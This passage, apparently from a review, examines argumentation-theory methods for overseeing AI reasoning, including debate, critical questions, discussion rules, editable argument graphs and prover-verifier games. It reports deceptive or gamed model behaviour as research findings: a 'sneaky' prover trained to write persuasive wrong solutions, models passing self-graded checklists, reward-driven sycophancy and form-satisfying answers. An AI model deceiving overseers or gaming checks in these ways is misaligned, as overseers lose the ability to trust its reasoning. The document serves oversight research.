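In most debate experiments, "lying" means defending the answer the researchers know is wrong, whereas a person who lies also believes that what they say is false. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They asked GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. A model counted as believing an answer if it gave that answer most often in five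 runs and kept to it when the researchers reworded the question. All four models had stable answers to 145 of the questions.

The models then debated these questions, each arguing both sides. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winners. All four models won more often when they defended the position they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Another model, GPT-5-chat, also compared individual arguments in pairs. In each pair, the same model had argued for and against its own position on the same question. For all four models, GPT-5-chat usually rated the argument against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and examples, although the side defending the model's own position won more debates.

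Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take models more effort and produce more elaborate accounts, as it does in people, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds. A simpler explanation is that speakers see little need to defend a position they find obvious. A parent who is sure that 10 o'clock is best might say so in three sentences, as in the school argument, but would look up bus timetables and sunset times if told to argue for 8.

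The debate wins also have a simpler explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, gave the same verdict on a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating and which side each defended. It evidently had leanings of its own, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. If the debaters tended to share those leanings, they would win more often when arguing for what they believed largely because the judge already agreed with them, rather than because lying is hard.

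The comparison of individual arguments matters more to anyone who hopes to use quality ratings as a guide to truth. In this experiment, a judge who always sided with the clearer argument that cited more evidence would have tended to choose the position the model rejected. On factual questions that a model usually gets right, the same habit would lead the judge away from the truth. The experiment can't show that this happens, because its questions had no answer key and no people took part. No one checked whether the evidence was real or supported the conclusion, so a higher rating for evidence may reflect only that an argument cited more of it.

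## Can argumentation theory be turned into a method of oversight?

Debate gives a judge objections to an argument, but the judge still has to decide which objections matter and whether the other side has answered them. Argumentation theory has standards for both decisions, which researchers have built into checklists, rules for discussion, graphs that people can edit, and rewards for training. Checklists and graphs can show where an argument is weak if someone knows enough to recognise the weakness. Rewards have done less well. In a 2026 experiment, training a model to write better-rated moral arguments made it more decisive but did not improve its moral judgement.

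### Putting critical questions to a model's reasoning

The simplest method is to question a model's reasoning before accepting its answer. Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, wrote eight questions for this purpose, based on the parts of Toulmin's model:

1. Are the premises clearly defined?
2. Do evidence or accepted facts support them?
3. Does the reasoning connect premises to conclusions logically?
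4. Are those connections valid?
5. Is the reasoning free of fallacies?
6. Does the conclusion follow from the premises?
7. Does the reasoning fit with established knowledge?
8. Is the conclusion plausible?

The model writes a plan for solving a problem, divided into premises and conclusions, without giving an answer. It then answers the eight questions about its own plan. If at least seven answers are favourable, it follows the plan and writes its reply. Otherwise it starts again with a new plan. After five failed rounds the pass mark drops to five favourable answers, and after ten rounds the model uses its latest plan whatever the result.

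Castagna and colleagues tried this on 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics questions from MT-Bench, a standard test. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 10. The table compares the method with a plain prompt and a prompt to think step by step.

| Model | Reasoning: plain | Step by step | Critical questions | Mathematics: plain | Step by step | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.95 | 9.25 | 9.80 | 9.80 |
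| GPT-4o | 8.30 | 8.20 | 8.45 | 9.50 | 8.95 | 9.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.45 | 8.25 | 8.90 | 8.75 | 8.85 | 9.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.05 | 7.50 | 8.40 | 8.95 | 9.35 | 9.55 |
| Nemotron 51B | 6.75 | 7.70 | 7.30 | 8.75 | 8.55 | 9.15 |

The critical questions gave the best or joint best score in nine of the ten comparisons, but the average gain was only about 5%. Each score is an average over 20 replies, so GPT-4o's gain of 0.1 in mathematics amounts to two points across all 20. The researchers also prompted the judge again when it misread a reference answer or marked a reply down for being too long, which could have favoured one method over another.

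When Llama and Nemotron wrote a plan and followed it without answering the questions, they achieved a little under half of the total improvement, so the questions seem to account for the rest.

The method's main weakness is that one model writes the plan, answers the questions and marks the answers. The questions are so general that answering them takes the ability they are supposed to test. A model that mistakes an invalid step for a valid one will also answer that its connections are valid. For the school argument, a model could answer that evidence supports the premises because Dr Lee is a sleep researcher. Walton's more specific question about the expert's field is more likely to reveal that Lee has studied only adult shift workers.

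Retrying adds to the problem. Suppose that every plan a model can write for some problem is flawed, but the model still answers each question favourably 70% of the time. If the answers are independent, a flawed plan has about a 26% chance of getting at least seven favourable answers out of eight, and the chance that at least one of the first five plans does so is about 77%. These numbers are invented, but letting a model retake any checklist until it passes makes a flawed plan more likely to get through. Castagna and colleagues found that some flawed plans got through, especially with weaker models. They never saw the method produce an answer that the model couldn't have reached without it, so the questions probably help a model choose among answers it might have given anyway.

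Giving some answer after ten failed rounds makes sense on an exam, but an overseer would usually want the model to stop and report the failure. *TRACE* proposes a system with this option. An agent can't store a memory or carry out a plan until the system has recorded what the agent claimed, what evidence it offered, which tests the claim failed and what is still missing. In the paper's example, a program planning a flood rescue assigns high confidence to a route, but the evidence behind its prediction is poor. The system holds the plan, requests a drone observation, and then approves a different route. The example is only an illustration, and the paper reports no experiments.

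### Teaching people to ask the questions

Critical questions might also make people better judges. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a tutor that discusses a fallacious text with a student who finds it convincing. In one example, a student thinks a political candidate is unsuitable because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals. The weak part is the warrant, the assumption that a friend's scandals show that the candidate is unfit. The tutor asks for cases in which the friend's behaviour harmed the candidate's work.

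At each turn, the tutor looks for the first thing the student's argument needs. If the student asks what is wrong with the text, the tutor explains. If the student has given no evidence, it asks for some. If the link between evidence and claim is missing, it challenges the assumption, and if the argument is complete but flawed, it refutes it. A second model checks that the reply follows the chosen strategy. The tutor also keeps a list of the points in dispute, so a student can't win by repeating an earlier argument.

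GPT-4o held its position much more often with this structure. With a simple instruction to act as a tutor, it did so in 8.7% of 1,000 conversations with simulated students. This rose to 48.1% with a description of the common mistakes to avoid, and to 87.9% with the full system. Twenty people who then talked to both the simple tutor and the full system rated their helpfulness at 3.35 and 4.15 out of 5, respectively.

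These ratings don't show that anyone learned to spot fallacies, because Shi and colleagues report no test in which participants judged new arguments afterwards. The tutor also treats the text as fallacious from the start and counts conceding as a failure, so a student with a good defence of the text will meet the same resistance as one without. People taught only with bad examples might start to reject every appeal to an expert, like the classifier that Singh and colleagues tested. A fair trial would teach with both sound and fallacious arguments, then test participants on both.

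### Rules for a critical discussion

Questions are of little use if the other side can evade them. Pragma-dialectics, a theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam, has rules against evasion. It describes an ideal discussion in which two people try to resolve a disagreement on its merits. They first establish what they disagree about, then agree on rules and shared premises, then argue, and finally decide whether either side should change its position. In this theory, breaking any of the discussion's ten rules is a fallacy.

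The table gives each rule in plain words, with an assessment of how far the software running a debate between models could enforce it.

| Rule | What it requires | Could software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Neither side stops the other from stating or doubting a position. | Yes, by guaranteeing turns |
| Burden of proof | A side defends its position when the other side asks. | Partly. Software can demand a reason or a retraction, but a bad reason may still get through. |
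| Standpoint | An attack addresses the position the other side actually took. | Partly, by making the attacker quote it |
| Relevance | A defence bears on the position at issue. | No, this takes judgement |
| Unexpressed premise | Nobody denies their own hidden premises or invents some for the other side. | Partly, by asking the arguer to accept or reject each proposed premise |
| Starting point | Nobody denies an agreed premise or treats a disputed one as agreed. | Yes, with a record of what each side has accepted |
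| Argument scheme | A conclusive defence uses a suitable scheme correctly. | No, someone has to judge the answers to the critical questions |
| Validity | The reasoning is valid, or becomes valid once its hidden premises are stated. | Only after a correct translation into logic |
| Closure | A side whose defence fails retracts its position, and a side that meets a conclusive defence drops its doubts. | Only after someone has ruled on the defence |
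| Usage | Both sides write clearly and interpret each other carefully. | No, this takes judgement |

Software can do the most to prevent shifting ground. Suppose the parent claims that the schools should open at 10, hears the objection about buses, and replies that teenagers need more sleep. The reply may be true, but it defends a different claim. A program that records commitments could require the parent to answer the objection or formally withdraw the original claim. PERSUASIO already keeps such a record, but its errors in identifying moves show that even this enforcement isn't purely mechanical.

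Some of the rules need changing for oversight. The starting-point rule forbids either side from challenging a premise that both have accepted. Two copies of the same model may accept the same false premise, and neither could then challenge it. Letting an overseer reopen any agreed premise would solve this, but only when the overseer has some reason to doubt the premise.

The closure rule conflicts with how most debate experiments work. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the consultancy instructions require the model to keep to its assigned view even if that view conflicts with its prior knowledge. Such instructions make sense because an experiment can't measure whether a judge sees through a false case if the model immediately gives it up. But training a model this way gives it practice defending positions it should abandon.

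A compromise would be to apply closure only to premises, so that debaters could keep their final positions. If the parent can't show that Lee knows anything about teenagers, the parent has to withdraw the appeal to Lee but can still argue for 10 o'clock from the figures on marks. The board would then see how much support remains. Somebody still has to rule that the appeal failed, and a model judge might do so because of the opponent's style. None of the debate experiments described earlier enforced all ten rules, so there is no direct evidence that doing so would help a judge.

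### A graph that people can correct

Discussions leave a long transcript, and a person who disagrees with the outcome may not know which sentence to dispute. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had models produce a small graph of arguments, so that a person can change one part and see the effect. Their system decides whether a claim is true in three steps:

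1. A model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In the larger version, it also writes one argument for and one against each of these, for seven nodes in all.
2. The model gives each argument a confidence score, which becomes its base score.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the strength of the claim. The system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

Suppose the claim is that opening schools at 10 would raise marks, and its base score is 0.5. The model gives 0.8 to the supporting argument that pupils would sleep longer and 0.9 to the attacking argument that they would go to bed later. The attack is stronger by 0.1, so the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the system rejects it.

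A board member who knows that the attacking argument rests on one anecdote can lower its score to 0.5. The supporter is then stronger by 0.3, the claim rises to 0.65, and the system accepts it. Alternatively, the board member can leave the scores alone and add an argument against the attacker, citing a trial in which bedtimes didn't change. If this new argument has a base score of 0.8, it cuts the attacker's strength to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and raises the claim to 0.81. Freedman and colleagues describe a real case in which lowering a fallacious attack's score from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected a wrong verdict.

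They also prove that raising the score of an argument for the claim can't weaken the claim, and raising the score of an argument against it can't strengthen it. An ordinary chatbot has no such guarantee, because it may change its answer for reasons unrelated to a user's objection. The guarantee covers only the direction of the effect. For example, if the claim has a second attacker with a strength of 1, weakening the first doesn't change the claim's strength under DF-QuAD.

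The graphs reduced accuracy only slightly in most tests. The table shows results for the two strongest models in the study on sets of 500 claims, half of them true. Each graph has one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it.

| Model and type of claim | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Graph, model scores the claim | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
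| GPT-4o mini, strategic reasoning | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

The last two columns show that accuracy was 7 to 9 percentage points lower when the claim started at 0.5, so that only the supporting and attacking arguments could decide the verdict. Much of the system's accuracy therefore came from the model's own score for the claim, which the graph doesn't explain. This limits oversight, because a person can see that the model gave the claim 0.8 and can change the number, but can't see why the model gave that score.

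*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) found something similar with a newer system. Changing only the model that supplied the starting score for each candidate answer raised accuracy from 75.3% to 78.4%. The study also gives better evidence that the formal calculation is useful. Given the same arguments, the calculation was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for a model that read the arguments as text and 75.1% for a model that received the whole graph. A version that also used Dung's all-or-nothing acceptance reached only 75.4%, so graded scores seem to suit these tasks better.

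The scores usually come from asking a model how confident it is. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) found that this simple method worked better than considerably more complex ones.

The proofs show that the graph will respond properly to a correction, but not that people will make good corrections, and Freedman and colleagues left human evaluation for later work. One obstacle is the size of the graphs. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web version with a slider for each score and buttons for adding arguments. It limits graphs to two layers below the claim to avoid overloading users, but each argument can have up to four supporters and four attackers, so a graph can still contain 73 arguments. *GroundWork* (2026) addresses the risk that people will overlook what the language model has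 added. Its graph follows Toulmin's model of argument, and the language model's proposals count only once a person accepts them.

People can also use corrections to get the answer they want. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that recommends medical treatments by adapting a general graph to each patient. In a case study, the researchers corrected an unsuitable recommendation for radiotherapy by slightly raising the scores of the two arguments against it and lowering those of the four in favour, until the total fell just below 0.5. This shows the system is easy to correct, but someone who wrongly opposed radiotherapy could have made the same changes. Because the general graph applies to every patient, a hospital would need to record the reason for each change and test the change on other cases.

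### Rewarding good arguments

A checklist or graph does not change the model. Developers could instead train a model to argue well, and if good arguments lead to good judgement, its judgement should improve too. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, using moral dilemmas, which have no answer key on which to base an ordinary reward.

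The study used 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A model translated each dilemma into logic. Z3, the solver also used to check syllogisms in the belief bias experiments, then confirmed that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. This ruled out dilemmas with an easy compromise. Pairing each dilemma with each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, produced 780 prompts.

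The model in training was the smaller Gemma 4, which the researchers call 4B. For each prompt it wrote eight answers, all from the assigned ethical theory, and then judged them against one another:

1. It compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, which took 56 judgements. Its instructions drew on the fifteen-dimension taxonomy of argument quality.
2. When it preferred a different answer after the order changed, the pair counted as a tie.
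3. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties turned the results into a strength for each answer, with a penalty for being longer than the other seven.
4. Training made an answer more likely if its score was above the average of the other seven, and less likely if it was below.

The same model played both roles, so the judge also changed during training.

Before relying on this judge, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared it with human ratings of 15,000 pairs from IBM-ArgQ-30k. The judge gave a consistent preference on about two thirds of the pairs, and in 78.5% of those it chose the argument that people preferred. Agreement ranged from 55.0% where people hardly favoured either argument to 93.3% where their preference was strongest. A much larger version of Gemma 4 agreed with people only slightly more often (80.4%), but it left 10.7% of pairs undecided, compared with 33.5%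 for the smaller judge.

The paper concludes that its judge rates argument quality as human annotators do. But the human ratings in IBM-ArgQ-30k reflect relevance and effectiveness more than cogency, so a judge can match them and still be poor at checking premises.

The researchers then tested the model on questions it hadn't seen in training. The last column of the table shows the untrained model's results with four selected example answers in its prompt.

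| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whichever person was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
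| Correct morals chosen for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

The first two rows look like progress, since the model gave firmer verdicts and depended less on the order of the options. The other three don't, because sycophancy stayed about the same, the model accepted the user's framing more often, and it became worse at identifying the moral of a fable. The model itself decided which replies had accepted the user's framing, but the larger Gemma model rescored the same replies and also found an increase.

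Training changed the wording of the arguments more than anything else. "Must" and "should" became much more common, "because" and "though" became rarer, and the judge rewarded words of obligation more than any other feature. The model wrote more statements of what people had to do and fewer reasons and exceptions. In Toulmin's terms, its claims became stronger, while its warrants and rebuttals took up less space.

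### Why better-rated arguments did not bring better judgement

The reward did not depend on whether the verdict was sound. The model had to argue from whichever ethical theory the prompt assigned, and Z3 had checked that the duties conflicted but not which duty should prevail. An answer could score well by defending a poor verdict decisively. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to use the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied. They haven't tested this explanation, but the results with four examples fit it. The examples made the model even firmer and also made it accept the user's framing in 29% of cases.

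A second problem with comparing answers only with one another is that if all eight accept the same false premise, none loses points for it. The researchers say answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty for a similar reason, since an answer lost points only for being longer than its rivals. A shared factual mistake could survive in the same way, and the judge was unlikely to notice it because the judge had the same knowledge as the writer.

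The trained model's arguments may not have become more cogent. No person rated them, and the researchers had tested the judge only on arguments written by people. On the model's own answers, the judge's overall preference followed its dialectical ratings most closely and its rhetorical ratings least. If those ratings were reliable, the reward should have favoured answers that dealt well with objections, but the model made fewer concessions after training. The judge may therefore have given dialectical ratings without assessing how well the answers dealt with objections.

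These results come from one small model, and each version of the training ran only once. Two variations, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, likewise made verdicts more consistent without improving judgement. A stronger or independent judge might do better, but the experiment didn't include one. The results do show that developers shouldn't treat consistent verdicts as evidence of good ones.

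In their 2024 survey, Wachsmuth and colleagues recommended teaching models the theories of argument quality, not only fine-tuning them to reproduce ratings. The judge here received the theory in its instructions, which was evidently not enough for a model of this size. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) instead uses theory in training. Models trained on reconstructions of existing arguments did better on later critical-thinking tasks. Training a model to analyse arguments may be safer than rewarding it for winning comparisons, because a reconstruction has to match a given text, so style is less likely to earn a reward.

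### Training for reasoning that others can check

If an answer key exists, developers can reward a model for being both right and easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to solve grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the models only for right answers, people with limited time found the solutions harder to evaluate. Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier.

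The prover plays one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that do. Training alternates between the models. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including wrong ones from earlier rounds, and then the prover learns to convince the new verifier. The aim is to satisfy two conditions:

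- **Completeness:** the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind can write.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for ideal players, these conditions hold if and only if the game is in equilibrium with the verifier moving first, but real models only approximate this.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover solved more problems. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only the small model's verdicts. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that a weak model can stand in for people during training. However, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors grew subtler. Since the method also trains a prover that is better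 at deceiving people, its safety depends on using the helpful one.

The game has two advantages over the moral tournament. Correctness counts towards the reward, and one player's only task is to find arguments that are convincing but wrong. However, an argument counts as correct if its final answer is correct, so the verifier could learn to accept some bad reasoning.

Making solutions easier to check also reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues' model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by having one model learn to solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check, while keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator again supplies convincing wrong solutions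 for the verifier to practise on.

With Llama 2 7B as solver and translator, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A single prover trained with roughly the original method was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of that method didn't let the prover reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. They didn't test the translations with people, so it isn't known whether people would find them easier to check.

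A translated solution doesn't show how the solver found its answer. A judge who only wants to know whether the argument is good doesn't need that information, but its absence is a serious limitation for an overseer who wants to know what the model was trying to do. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish these two aims and pursue only the first.

The bigger obstacle is that both games need known correct answers for training, and nobody has one for a question such as when schools should open. A developer could train a model on mathematics and hope that it also writes checkable policy arguments, but neither study tested this. Defeasible arguments can fail because of something they leave out, and practice on arithmetic does little to train a verifier to detect such omissions.

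### Objections and replies

**Critical questions can go on forever**, because every answer can prompt another. If the parent says that Lee ran a trial, the board can ask who took part, then how Lee chose them, and so on. The rules on burden of proof help, because they eventually require the asker to say what is wrong with the answer. *TRACE* also includes explicit stopping rules. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of a critic came from its first message, which suggests that a few rounds may often be enough. No general rule can set the number of rounds, since a reversible change to school hours needs less questioning than a new drug.

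Asking critical questions doesn't verify an argument's premises, because a model can answer a question about Lee's trial by inventing the trial. The remedy is to connect the method to a source outside the model. ArgLLM-App lets users upload trusted documents for the model to use, and in the flood example in *TRACE*, a drone is sent to check. Critical questions are still useful because they identify which fact is worth checking, so a person doesn't have to check them all. If nobody can check that fact, the argument should not be accepted, however good the answer sounds.

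**The methods take too much work.** Castagna and colleagues' procedure can take ten rounds for one reply, and the moral tournament needed 43,680 judgements for a single pass through its 780 prompts. An overseer could reduce the work by using the methods only where they are likely to help. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, the graph helped most when the model's confidence in its first answer was close to 50%. But checking only uncertain answers will miss the errors a model makes with confidence, so high-stakes decisions need checking even when the model is sure.

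**Models will learn to satisfy the form.** A model that is rewarded for passing a checklist may learn to write answers that pass without reasoning any better. *TRACE* accepts part of this objection, saying that its scores measure compliance with a stated policy and not the quality of the reasoning. In the moral tournament, the model received detailed standards of good argument and began using the word "must" often, which shows how easily this could happen.

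Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the critical questions out of training and using them only to check the finished model. They can also have a different model or a person choose questions that fit the particular argument, because a model can't have learned a stock answer to a question that wasn't in its training. Calvo Figueras and Agerri hope their benchmark will encourage research into whether such questions improve automated reasoning and people's critical thinking. Until such research exists, a completed checklist is weak evidence for the school argument, and the board would do better to find out for itself whom Lee has studied.
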